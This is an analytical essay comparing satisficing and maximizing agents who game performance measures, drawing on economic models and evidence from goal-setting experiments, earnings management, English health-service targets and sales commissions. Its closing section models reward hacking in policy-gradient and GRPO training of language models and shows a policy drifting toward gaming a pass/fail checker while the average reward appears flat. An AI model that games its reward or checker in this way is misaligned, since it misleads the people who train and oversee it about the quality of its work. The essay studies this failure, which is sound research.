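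The theory assumes that the system divides its effort as a maximizer would. Wang and Huang argue that the system need only behave as if it were maximizing. They allow an exception for systems that don't respond to evaluation at all. A satisficing agent is a different exception, because it responds only until its score is good enough. In the example with two qualities, an even split of one unit of effort scores 0.71, so a system that starts there and is satisfied with 0.7 has no reason to change the split.

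### Adding a way to game the example

Suppose the agent in the three-action example has a fourth action, gaming, which costs 1.5 and registers as a success with probability 0.95. Gaming is worth nothing to the principal, who has to pay the bonus before finding this out.

Gaming is cheaper than hard work and registers as a success more often, so it always pays the agent more. It also beats idling above a bonus of 2, where working normally is still worth less than idling. A maximizing agent therefore idles below a bonus of 2 and games from 2 upward, and no bonus on this measure will get it to work honestly. The principal does best to pay no bonus and expects 2.4 from an idle agent, compared with 6.3 before gaming was possible. If it went on paying 5, it would lose 4.75 on average. (If gaming cost the agent 1.875 or more, a bonus of 2.5 would again get it to work.)

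Now suppose the agent has an aspiration of 0.8 and considers gaming last, after idling, working and working hard. At a bonus of 3, idling is worth 0.6 to the agent and working is worth 0.8, so it stops at working and never considers gaming, which is worth 1.35. The principal's expected payoff is 5.4, whereas it would expect to lose 2.85 with a maximizing agent.

Gaming makes it more dangerous to pay this agent too little. In the three-action example, the agent refused any contract with a bonus below 3. When it can game, it refuses only bonuses below about 2.42. Between 2.42 and 3, the agent games, because gaming is good enough for it and working isn't. If the principal cuts the bonus from 3 to 2.9, the principal's expected profit falls from 5.4 to a loss of about 2.76. Paying too much does less harm, since the agent idles at a bonus of 4 or more, as it did before.

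### How the result breaks

Whether the agent works honestly at a bonus of 3 depends on its aspiration, how well honest work pays, its search order and what it has tried before. The table varies these factors one at a time for an agent that starts a new search each period.

| Change | Working is worth | Agent's choice at a bonus of 3 | Bonus that restores honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | works | |
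| Aspiration rises to 1.2 | 0.8 | games | 3.67 |
| Working succeeds only half the time | 0.5 | games | 3.6 |
| Agent considers gaming first | 0.8 | games | none |
| Agent has tried gaming once | 0.8 | games | about 3.1 |

The agent's aspiration might rise to 1.2 after it compares itself with better-paid colleagues. The principal can respond by paying 3.67, and it then expects a payoff of 5.0 instead of 5.4. But it has to know that the aspiration has risen, and it can't learn this from the measure, because an agent that starts gaming registers more successes than it did when it worked.

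Honest work may also become harder. If normal work succeeds only half the time, the principal can still get it with a bonus of 3.6. But if its success rate falls to 0.45 or lower, any bonus large enough to make normal work satisfactory also makes idling satisfactory. The agent then games at bonuses from about 2.42 to about 3.67, works hard from about 3.67 up to 4, and idles from 4 upward. If the success rate of hard work also fell, from 0.9 to 0.825 or lower, no bonus would get the agent to do either normal or hard work.

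No bonus helps if the agent considers gaming before working, because gaming becomes satisfactory at a lower bonus than working does. The principal has to make gaming harder to do or harder to find. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly argue that a principal can encourage a maximizing agent to do a task by removing its incentives to do something else, and that employers rely on such restrictions when performance is hard to measure.

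The agent in the example considers gaming late, but an agent that considers the easiest actions first might not. Gaming takes more effort than normal work but less than hard work, so this agent would consider it after normal work and before hard work. If gaming were the easiest way to succeed, as many models of cheating assume, the agent would consider it before any honest work.

An agent can also begin gaming after a single experiment. Suppose it tries gaming once, and its aspiration then moves a tenth of the way from 0.8 towards gaming's expected payoff of 1.35, under the adjustment rule with $\lambda = 0.9$:

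$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1.35 = 0.855 .$$

Honest work is worth only 0.8, so it no longer satisfies the agent. The agent goes back to gaming, and its aspiration climbs towards 1.35. If the aspiration follows the actual payoff instead, a successful attempt raises it to 0.87, so honest work again fails to satisfy the agent. One attempt in twenty fails and lowers the aspiration to 0.57, after which the agent is content to idle.

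Paying more than the aspiration requires protects against gaming only for a while. At a bonus of 3.5, honest work is worth 1.1, and one attempt at gaming raises the aspiration from 0.8 to only about 0.90, so the agent returns to honest work. But after some time at this bonus, its aspiration rises to about 1.1, and one attempt at gaming then makes honest work unsatisfactory. The occasional increases in aspiration that lead Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent to its best action would lead it to game in this setting.

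### The conditions for less gaming

Let $p_h$ and $c_h$ be the measured success rate and cost of an honest action, and $p_g$ and $c_g$ those of gaming. A satisficing agent can choose the honest action where a maximizing agent would game if

$$p_g b - c_g \;>\; p_h b - c_h \;\ge\; A .$$

A satisficing agent games a measure less than a maximizing agent when gaming pays more than honest work, the satisficing agent considers honest work before gaming, and its aspiration stays at or below what honest work pays. If gaming didn't pay more, the maximizing agent might be honest too. These conditions prevent the satisficing agent from gaming but don't guarantee effort, which also requires that every easier action it considers before honest work fall short of its aspiration.

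A satisficing agent can also game when a maximizing agent would not. Suppose gaming costs 2 and the bonus is 2.7. Working is then worth 0.62, gaming 0.565 and idling 0.54, so a maximizing agent works. Now take a satisficing agent with an aspiration of 0.55 that considers idling, then gaming, then working. It stops at gaming, which meets its aspiration, and never compares gaming with working.

### Does gaming only move to agents just below the threshold?

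Even when the conditions hold for some agents, others will fall short. Satisficing might therefore only shift gaming to agents just below their threshold, rather than reduce it. That depends on whether gaming would be worthwhile without a threshold.

Suppose agents earn 1 for each unit of measured output, and each can add up to 10 fake units. A satisficing agent wants a payoff of 100 and fakes no more than it needs to. A goal-oriented agent gets an extra 3 in utility if its pay reaches 100. The table shows how many units each agent fakes.

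| Honest output | Maximizing agent, each fake unit costs 0.5 | Satisficing agent, each fake unit costs 0.5 | Maximizing agent without a goal, each fake unit costs 1.5 | Goal-oriented agent, each fake unit costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 98 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 85 | 10 | aspiration out of reach | 0 | 0 |

The satisficing agents and the goal-oriented agents both fake most when they are just below 100. But satisficing has reduced the amount of faking, while the goal has created faking where there was none. So an observer who finds gaming concentrated just below a threshold can't tell from that alone whether the threshold has increased or reduced gaming.

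The same problem arises if the principal puts the threshold in the contract by paying a lump sum for reaching 100. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argued that tying pay to targets makes people game the system twice, first when they negotiate the target and again when they try to meet it. He wanted firms to remove targets from their pay formulas.

Economists and computer scientists disagree about which agents game a threshold because they make different assumptions about honest effort. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a firm that accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold, as a lender might with credit scores. A person can manipulate the score or make a real improvement. Improvement costs more but usually raises the score further.

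Suppose acceptance is worth 1. Manipulation costs 0.1 and adds 0 to 10 points, while improvement costs 0.4 and adds 5 to 15, with every amount in each range equally likely. Someone 2 points short has an 80% chance of acceptance by manipulating, which is worth 0.7 after the cost. Improvement would guarantee acceptance but is worth only 0.6 after its cost. People less than 3 points short therefore manipulate, those between 3 and 11 points short improve, and those further away do nothing.

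Gaming just below a threshold is common in these models but not inevitable. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), improving or cheating takes more effort the more points a person needs, and part of any real improvement lasts into the next period. When the threshold is in the middle of the range, people close to it improve, those further away cheat, and those furthest away do nothing. Someone close to the threshold can reach it honestly with little effort and keep much of the skill, whereas someone who cheats has to do so again every period.

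### Can the principal set a threshold within reach?

One reply to the sceptic is that the principal can choose a threshold that honest work will meet. Huang and colleagues support this even for maximizing agents. If reaching the threshold has no effect on a person's skill, nobody cheats when the threshold is low enough, and nobody improves when it is too high. They also show that, under mild conditions, a series of rising thresholds can bring people to any level through honest effort alone.

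There is a limit to what any threshold can achieve. Let $\beta$ be the value today of one unit received next period, and $\gamma$ the share of a skill that survives until then. If improvement costs $c^+$ per point and cheating costs $c^-$, nobody ever improves when

$$(1-\beta\gamma)\,c^+ > c^- .$$

The left side is the cost of a point of skill minus what that point saves next period. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, the principal can encourage honest effort as long as improvement costs no more than about 3.6 times as much as cheating. If skill did not last, the principal could do so only when improvement cost no more than cheating.

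A threshold can also be too low. If promotion improves people's skills, for instance through better teaching, they may cheat to get over a low threshold and rely on the promotion to catch up.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh recommend the opposite adjustment. A firm that anticipates strategic behaviour sets a stricter threshold than one that doesn't. In the numerical example, if the firm raises its threshold by 2 points, someone who was 2 points short is now 4 points short and switches from manipulation to improvement. Someone who had just qualified now falls short and manipulates. The firm still gains because most of the people who then manipulate are already qualified, and it wants to accept them.

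These recommendations require a lot of knowledge. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's firm knows the distribution of scores, the cost of each action and how much each is likely to raise a score. The designer in Huang and colleagues' model knows how quickly skills fade and how much people care about the future. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) works out when an evaluator can induce a particular kind of effort, which also depends on how each kind of effort affects the measure.

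With a satisficing agent, the principal needs to know the agent's aspiration, how often honest work succeeds, and when the agent will come across gaming in its search. The sceptic need only assume that the principal doesn't know one of these, or that it has to offer everyone the same contract. Suppose a principal offers the same bonus to three agents who consider gaming last and have aspirations of 0.75, 1.0 and 1.3.

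| Bonus | Aspiration 0.75 | Aspiration 1.0 | Aspiration 1.3 | Principal's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | works | games | games | −0.1 |
| 3.5 | works | works | games | 2.3 |
| 3.83 | idles | works | works | 3.8 |

No bonus gets all three agents to work, because the third works only if the bonus is at least 3.83, and the first will idle once it reaches 3.75. But at the highest bonus in the table, nobody games, and the principal earns more than the 2.4 it could expect from a maximizing agent. So the principal can prevent gaming if it knows only the highest aspiration and accepts some idling.

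Principals often choose targets that agents can reach. Merchant and Manzoni, in *The achievability of budget targets in profit centers*, found that most of the targets in 54 profit centres were achievable eight or nine years out of ten. But a principal who uses past results to judge what is attainable gives agents a reason to hide what they can do. An LSE blog post on budgeting describes managers who hold back effort because beating a target raises the next one, although the authors' own research found this "only half true at best".

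Past results are also misleading if some of them come from gaming. Abbas and Matheson's method raises a manager's target when the manager finds a better option. If that option is a way of inflating revenue, and the principal believes the new forecast, the target still rises from $3 million to $4.1 million. A manager who then wanted to go back to honest work would be less likely to meet it.

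## Evidence from people and organisations that fall short of targets

If people game measures as a satisficing agent does, they should do it more after falling short of their aspirations and stop once they have enough. Researchers have found many people and organisations that game after falling short. It is harder to establish whether they then stop, because in most studies they had little to gain from gaming further.

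### Lying about a missed goal

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 students a word puzzle. In each of seven one-minute rounds, students made as many words as they could from seven letters. The experimenters told 57 of them only to do their best. Another 44 had a goal of nine words per round with no payment for meeting it, and 53 had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it. The goal was difficult, since it matched the 90th percentile of performance in a pilot study.

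The students then checked their own words and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine or more. The experimenters left the room, and students put their word lists and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, so lying seemed safe. But each student had received a unique set of letters in the final round, so the experimenters could match the lists to the answers without learning anyone's name.

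| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal and $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Average share of missed rounds that a student claimed as successes | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Overstatements after exactly eight words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

Both groups with goals overstated significantly more than the students who were just doing their best. The two goal groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the number of valid words did not differ significantly either. Careless counting can't explain the pattern, because careless students would also have understated their results, and overstatements clearly outweighed understatements only in the groups with goals.

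A student who cared only about money would have claimed all seven rounds and kept $14, but about 70% of the students who could earn money never overstated their performance. Some students also lied about reaching a goal that paid nothing, which money cannot explain. The goal itself mattered to these students, as it does to a goal-oriented agent.

Students lied mostly about near misses. Those who lied about some missed rounds and admitted others averaged 7.46 words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in those they admitted missing. A false claim earned $2 either way, so the difference must lie in how the students felt about lying. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and that a narrow miss is harder to admit.

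The experiment has two limits as a test of satisficing. Students could lie only after the minute was up, when they could no longer make more words, so nobody had to choose between lying and working harder. Students who had made nine words had nothing left to overstate, so the experiment can't show whether people who are satisfied stop cheating.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *The Dark Side of Goal Setting* (2002), did compare people who missed their goals with people who met them. In its scenario studies, respondents rated those who missed their goals as significantly more likely to behave unethically. But these ratings measure what respondents expected of other people, which may differ from what people do.

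Later work suggests that the kind of goal matters. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, combined laboratory and field studies. They found that goals for results did more harm as they became harder, and that learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance. A satisficing model would predict the greater harm from harder goals if those goals leave more people dissatisfied with what they can achieve honestly.

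### The dispute over goal setting

Researchers had a bad-tempered argument about how much these findings should worry managers. In 1990, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed goal-setting theory, reviewed nearly 400 studies, most of them about the benefits of specific, difficult goals. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argued in *Goals Gone Wild* that researchers had overstated these benefits and that goals also do systematic harm.

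Locke and Latham replied in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* (2009), objecting to the critics' use of anecdotes. In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), the critics repeated that goals are like a strong medicine, which managers should prescribe carefully and monitor closely.

The Sears case shows why anecdotes are weak evidence here. Schweitzer and colleagues report that Sears set difficult goals for its car-repair advisers in the early 1990s. California regulators then found that its repair shops did unnecessary work 90% of the time, and the chairman partly blamed the way Sears set goals. Without similar shops that had no goals, nobody can tell how much of the unnecessary work the goals caused.

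The word experiment has a comparison group, so Locke and Latham's objection applies less to it. But its participants could lie easily, and Schweitzer and colleagues accept that goals may not increase lying much where other people can see the results. Goals raised output in the experiment by Corgnet and colleagues, but agents there had no obvious way to inflate their results. Studies like that are good evidence that goals increase effort, but they can't show how often goals lead people to cheat.

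### Earnings that just reach the target

Executives can inflate the results on which others judge them by setting aside less for bad debts, delaying maintenance or cutting prices to bring sales forward. Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, looked for signs of this in the quarterly earnings of 5,387 firms from 1974 to 1996.

If nobody adjusted earnings, the number of reports should change smoothly from one cent of earnings per share to the next. Degeorge and colleagues found too few reports just below three thresholds and too many at or just above them. The thresholds were a profit of one cent a share, earnings in the same quarter a year earlier, and financial analysts' average forecast. Their test values for these thresholds were 4.36, 6.61 and 5.63 respectively, where a value above 2 indicates a break in the pattern.

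Reported earnings clustered just above a profit of one cent whether or not firms met the other two thresholds, last year's earnings and analysts' forecasts. Last year's earnings mattered only to firms that made a profit, and analysts' forecasts mattered only to firms that had met both other thresholds. This could mean that executives deal with one goal at a time, as a satisficing manager might, or that boards and bankers care most about whether a firm makes money.

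Firms that only just reached a threshold also did worse the next year than firms that only just missed it. Degeorge and colleagues compared firms whose annual earnings fell 1 to 5 cents a share short of the previous year's with firms that matched the previous year's earnings or beat them by up to 4 cents. In the following year, median earnings rose by 13 cents among the firms that had narrowly missed and by 8 cents among the others. This is what one would expect if some of the firms that reached the threshold had brought earnings forward from the following year.

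None of this requires a satisficing executive. In the model that Degeorge and colleagues use, an executive maximizes pay over two years. The executive gets 1 for each unit of reported earnings and a bonus of 10 for at least matching the previous year. In the first year, the figure to match is zero. Adding $M$ units to this year's earnings takes

$$e^M - 1$$

units from next year's. Suppose true earnings vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10. An executive who is 2 short this year will cover the gap, even though this costs 6.4 next year. If the gap is more than about 2.2, it is no longer worth covering, and the executive does better to move some earnings into next year instead. An executive who is slightly above the target also holds earnings back, since whatever the firm reports this year becomes next year's target.

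Reported earnings therefore cluster at the target even though the executive is maximizing. A satisficing executive who looked for extra earnings only when short of the target could produce a similar cluster. The two executives should behave differently above the target, where the satisficing one has no reason to adjust earnings.

Degeorge and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Paul Healy, which found that managers were more likely to push earnings down when they had reached the upper or lower limit of their bonus plan. They also cite a 1995 study by Robert Holthausen, David Larcker and Richard Sloan, which confirmed this at the upper limit but not at the lower one. Managers at the upper limit still game the measure even though they already have the largest bonus they can get, presumably to save earnings for another year. This is good evidence of maximizing, at least among managers with capped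 bonuses.

### Hospital and ambulance targets

Public services offer clearer examples of gaming because inspectors have sometimes checked the records. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied the star ratings that the English health service introduced in 2001. By the mid-2000s, the ratings covered about 600 organisations, and managers risked public embarrassment or dismissal if their organisations missed their targets.

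Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some reached only 40%, but by 2003 even the worst reached nearly 70%. However, an inspection found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. In some, the number of recorded responses rose sharply at eight minutes and then fell away, which suggests that staff had reclassified slightly slower responses.

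Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. Some hospitals achieved this partly by making patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said this had happened.

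In the worst example, a major hospital's eye department met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor, the managers neglected a task that wasn't measured.

Some of the improvement may well have been real. In March 2003, almost no patients in England were recorded as having waited more than a year for a planned admission. The figures were 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because there was no systematic audit. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets.

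According to Bevan and Hood, ambulance services tried to reach 75% but not to exceed it. Satisficing managers might do this, but so would maximizing managers if the ratings gave no credit for doing better. Fear of a harder target next year has a similar effect. Bevan and Hood quote Alec Nove, a historian of the Soviet economy, who wrote that a wise factory director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

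### How to tell the agents apart

Clustering at a threshold is therefore weak evidence about what kind of agent produced it. It is more useful evidence if reaching the threshold brings no lump-sum reward. The table shows what three agents would do if each is paid for every unit of output and the threshold is 100 units. The satisficing agent aspires to earn what it would be paid for 100 units.

| Situation | Agent maximizing pay minus effort | Goal-oriented agent | Satisficing agent |
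|---|---|---|---|
| Lump-sum bonus at 100 | some cluster at 100 | some cluster at 100 | stops at 100 |
| Goal of 100, no extra pay | ignores the goal | some cluster at 100 | stops at 100 |
| Higher commission rate above 100 | avoids output close to 100 | some cluster at 100 | stops at 100 |
| Cheap way to game, found after passing 100 | games | games | doesn't game |

If agents maximize pay minus effort cost, a higher commission rate above a target, which sales managers call an accelerator, should leave a gap in output around the target. Suppose an agent earns 1 per unit up to a target of 100 and 1.5 per unit after that, and producing $q$ units has an effort cost of $q^2/160$. Producing 80 units earns it 80 at a cost of 40, and producing 120 earns it 130 at a cost of 90. Either way it nets 40, compared with 37.5 if it stops at exactly 100. Agents with higher effort costs produce less than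 80 and agents with lower costs produce more than 120, so no maximizing agent ends up between 80 and 120.

A goal can fill that gap. Suppose a less productive agent has a cost of $q^2/120$. Without a goal, it would produce 60 and have a payoff of 30 after costs, whereas producing 100 would reduce its payoff to 16.7. It will therefore produce exactly 100 if reaching a goal of 100 is worth more than 13.3 to it.

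*Kinks as Goals* (Kuhn and Yu, 2021) allows this test with 34,863 daily sales totals from 103 small menswear shops in China in 2016. Each shop had a team of two to seven people who shared a monthly target equal to the shop's sales in the same month of the previous year. Reaching the target earned each member a bonus worth 3.5% of average monthly pay and raised the commission rate by half. The rate rose again at 1.3 and 1.6 times the target, but there was no further bonus.

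Kuhn and Yu looked at the last day of the month, when a team could be close to a threshold or far from it depending on its earlier sales. Sales clustered at the target, which would happen whether teams were maximizing pay or trying to reach a goal. But sales also clustered at the two higher thresholds, where pay-maximizing teams should have left a gap. Kuhn and Yu argue that the teams adopted the thresholds as shared goals and behaved as if there were a psychological reward for reaching them. Pay slips labelled the ranges "Good", "Excellent" and "Superb", and team leaders often encouraged their staff to reach the next one.

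Sales would also cluster at a threshold if teams relaxed as soon as they reached it. Average sales rose on days when a threshold was within reach, which suggests that teams were working harder to reach it, although the higher commission rate would have the same effect. These results are about effort and don't show that people with goals like these would game a measure. Kuhn and Yu say that the shops had almost no scope to move sales between months.

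Software salespeople have plenty of scope to do so. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading software company whose commission rates rose with the amount a salesperson sold in a quarter. According to Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, the data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019) describes a typical scheme, in which the rate is 5% for someone who sells $500,000 in a quarter and 8% for someone who sells $1 million. If these rates apply to the whole amount, two $500,000 deals earn $50,000 in commission when they close in different quarters and $80,000 when they close in the same one.

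Larkin found that salespeople accepted significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. This cost the company 6–8% of its revenue. With accelerating commission, the reason to close another deal is often strongest in a quarter that is already going well. A salesperson who wanted only a certain income would offer discounts in poor quarters and stop once that income was secure. Larkin's findings therefore fit a maximizing salesperson better than a satisficing one, though we can't tell from them what income anyone aspired to.

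Gaming by people just short of a threshold can also spread through a chain of delegation. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior*, studied sales managers at 244 firms who had quotas of their own. Managers close to their quota had an incentive to keep poor performers and lower their targets, which Benson estimated explained 13–15% of such decisions. As in the word experiment, the gaming occurred near the target, but here money was at stake, so a pay-maximizing manager would do the same.

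Of these studies, the word experiment and the Chinese shops provide the best evidence that some people want to reach a threshold for its own sake. But we can't tell from them whether an agent is goal-oriented or satisficing. To find out, an experimenter would have to offer people who have already reached their goal an easy way to gain more by cheating, and see whether they take it.

### When poor results start a search

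Other research infers a firm's aspiration from its past results or those of similar firms, rather than from a threshold in its pay scheme. This research began with Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which developed Simon's ideas about organisations. Cyert and March argued that firms search for new ways of doing things mainly when they have a problem, such as a result below their aspiration. Managers first look for solutions close to the problem and to what the firm already does. If that fails, they search more widely, and they stop when they find something acceptable.

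Cyert and March's theory does not predict whether the solution a firm finds will be honest. A firm with poor sales in January can look for new customers or cheaper suppliers. By the last week of December it is too late for either to improve the year's results, and the nearest solution may be to manipulate the accounts. Even managers who would prefer an honest solution may then have no other way to meet the target.

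In *Incentives to Cheat* (2007), Jared Harris and Philip Bromiley found that financial misrepresentation was more common among firms that had performed poorly relative to their aspirations, as the theory predicts. Executives' incentive pay also made it more likely.

In *Why "Good" Firms Do Bad Things* (2010), Yuri Mishina and colleagues found that large American manufacturers were more likely to act illegally when they performed above their own aspirations. The simple model does not predict this, because a firm that has exceeded its aspiration has no reason to look for new options, legal or illegal.

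An aspiration that rises with experience might explain the result. A firm that has had an exceptional year may need another one to be satisfied, and its managers may see that they can't achieve this honestly. But managers who break the law now to avoid a disappointment later are planning ahead, whereas Cyert and March's firm only reacts to problems it already has. Good results might also encourage managers to take risks, or make them think they won't get caught.

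The illegal conduct may also have produced the good results, since a firm that fixes prices will look successful until it is caught. Researchers can count only the misconduct that is discovered. Auditors and regulators may look more closely at a firm whose results collapse, which would make misconduct seem more common among failing firms than it is. If so, successful firms may have committed even more misconduct than Mishina and colleagues could observe.

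## Whether a trained policy at a reward plateau is satisficing

People who train AI systems face a version of the principal's problem, since the score they reward is only a proxy for what they want. The average score usually climbs during training and then levels off, which makes a system look like Simon's house seller, who stops looking once an offer is acceptable. If the comparison held, a system whose honest results were good enough would not start gaming the score, even while training continued.

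### How policy-gradient training works

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that a trained system uses to choose its actions. It gives each possible action a probability, and training changes those probabilities. For a language model, an action can be a whole response. Researchers distinguish the *proxy reward*, the score used in training, from the *true reward*, which reflects what the designer wanted.

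Policy-gradient methods repeat a short cycle. The policy picks an action at random according to its current probabilities, and a checker scores it. The trainer subtracts a *baseline*, a reference value that is often an average of recent rewards. If the score was above the baseline, the trainer adjusts the network to make that action more likely. If it was below, the trainer makes the action less likely. The adjustment is

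$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\eta$ for the step size, $r$ for the reward, $b$ for the baseline and $\pi_\theta(a)$ for the probability of the chosen action. The last factor is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely. Because of the logarithm, this factor is larger for rare actions, which makes up for how seldom they occur.

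The introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the baseline as recentring the learning signal around what was expected, so that positive values mean better than expected. This sounds much like an aspiration level that adjusts with experience, since in both cases the learner shifts towards actions that beat a moving standard.

### Why a baseline is not an aspiration

The likeness breaks down when we average the adjustment over all the actions the policy might pick. Write $r_a$ for the average reward of action $a$. If the baseline does not depend on which action the policy picked, then

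$$\begin{aligned}
E[(r-b)\nabla\log\pi(a)] &= \sum_a \pi(a)\,(r_a-b)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = \nabla\sum_a \pi(a)\,r_a - b\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a)\\
&= \nabla E[r] - b\,\nabla 1 = \nabla E[r].
\end{aligned}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum doesn't change when the parameters do, and the baseline drops out. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same algebra for baselines that vary with the situation.

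Suppose a policy is equally likely to pick an action worth 10 or one worth 11, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of the better action. The table gives the adjustment to that parameter with a step size of 1.

| Baseline | After picking the 10 | After picking the 11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | +5.5 | 0.25 |
| 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | +5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |

The average is the same in every row, but the baseline of 10.5 removes all the noise. With a baseline of 20, both actions fall short every time, but the policy still learns to prefer the better one. The aspiration learner described earlier would end up choosing each action half the time there.

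The two rules respond differently to disappointing payoffs. For an agent that almost always works at a bonus of 5, a success beats its average payoff by 2 in 60% of periods, and a failure falls short by 3 in the other 40%. Under the policy-gradient rule, the effects of successes and failures cancel on average, so the agent keeps working. In the model of Börgers and Sarin, they don't cancel, because the agent's probability of working is already so high that it can barely rise after a success but can fall a lot after a failure.

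A trainer judges a baseline by how much noise it removes. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the best baseline by this measure is a weighted average of rewards, which may be far from the plain average if longer responses tend to score better. Noise can still affect the outcome, because with large steps a run of unlucky samples may make a good action so unlikely that the policy stops trying it. But the baseline does not set a reward level at which the policy stops improving.

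### The group average in language-model training

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many developers use to train language models to reason. The model answers the same prompt several times, and a checker scores each answer. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight answers are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73.

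An answer's own score is part of the group average, so this baseline depends on the action. The dependence is harmless, since Han and Hu show that subtracting the full group's average gives the same update as subtracting the average of the *other* answers, apart from a constant factor. For a group of eight, that factor is 7/8, which a slightly larger step size offsets.

Dividing by the standard deviation does more. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that it gives some questions more weight than others, depending on their difficulty. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Bay and Yearick work out the effect for right-or-wrong scores. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the update is

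$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions that make the correct and the incorrect answers more likely. A group split evenly gives the largest $\sigma$, and a group with all answers right or all wrong gives no update. Some trainers throw such unanimous groups away and sample more, a practice that biases the values of the remaining answers, according to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026).

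Subtracting a baseline from the reward can also change the average update when trainers cap the weights on responses. The responses often come from a slightly older copy of the policy, so trainers weight each one by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it, then cap extreme weights. Suppose the older copy games 10% of the time and the current policy 20%. The weights should be 2 for gaming and 0.89 for honest work, but a cap of 1.2 reduces the weight on gaming to 1.2. A constant reward of 1 for every action would then push the policy back towards the older copy's behaviour, and subtracting a baseline of 1 would remove the push. Han and Hu find that using the group average as the baseline removes this bias when trainers weight whole responses, but generally leaves some when they weight each word fragment separately. The bias comes from the capping and doesn't depend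 on whether a response was good enough.

### Gaming when the reward has a ceiling

A checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure cannot reward anything beyond a pass. It may also pass work that only looks right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, points out that a flawed proxy may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

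Suppose honest attempts pass with probability $p$, gaming always passes, and the policy games with probability $h$. The average proxy reward is $J = h + (1-h)p$, which rises by $1-p$ for each unit increase in $h$. Let the policy be a *softmax*, which gives each action a number, $u$ for gaming and $v$ for honesty, and sets

$$h = \frac{e^u}{e^u+e^v}.$$

Raising $u$ increases $h$ at the rate $h(1-h)$, and raising $v$ lowers it at the same rate. Training in small steps therefore moves $u$ up at the rate $h(1-h)(1-p)$ and $v$ down equally fast. Combining these gives

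$$\frac{dh}{dt} = h(1-h)\left(\frac{du}{dt}-\frac{dv}{dt}\right) = 2h^2(1-h)^2(1-p).$$

A policy that sometimes games the reward and sometimes works honestly will drift towards gaming unless its honest attempts always earn the full reward. An honest success rate of 99% slows the drift but does not stop it.

The table shows a policy that initially games 1% of its attempts and passes 90% of its honest ones. One unit of time is an update with a step size of 1.

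| Time | Attempts that game | Average proxy reward | Share of attempts that succeed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| 270 | 2.1% | 0.902 | 0.881 |
| 406 | 4.5% | 0.905 | 0.859 |
| 541 | 50% | 0.950 | 0.450 |
| 665 | 95% | 0.995 | 0.045 |

The proxy reward barely changes for the first 400 units of time, so an observer would probably conclude that training had reached a plateau. But the policy is drifting towards gaming throughout that period. A satisficing agent with an aspiration of 0.9 that considers honest work first would behave like the policy at the start of this table, but would never come to behave as the policy does at the end.

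The starting point acts somewhat like search order. When gaming is rare, the drift is proportional to $h^2$, because the policy seldom tries gaming and each trial changes a small probability only slightly. A policy that starts by gaming in 0.1% of attempts takes about nine times as long to reach 50%. If it starts at one in a billion, it may never game during training.

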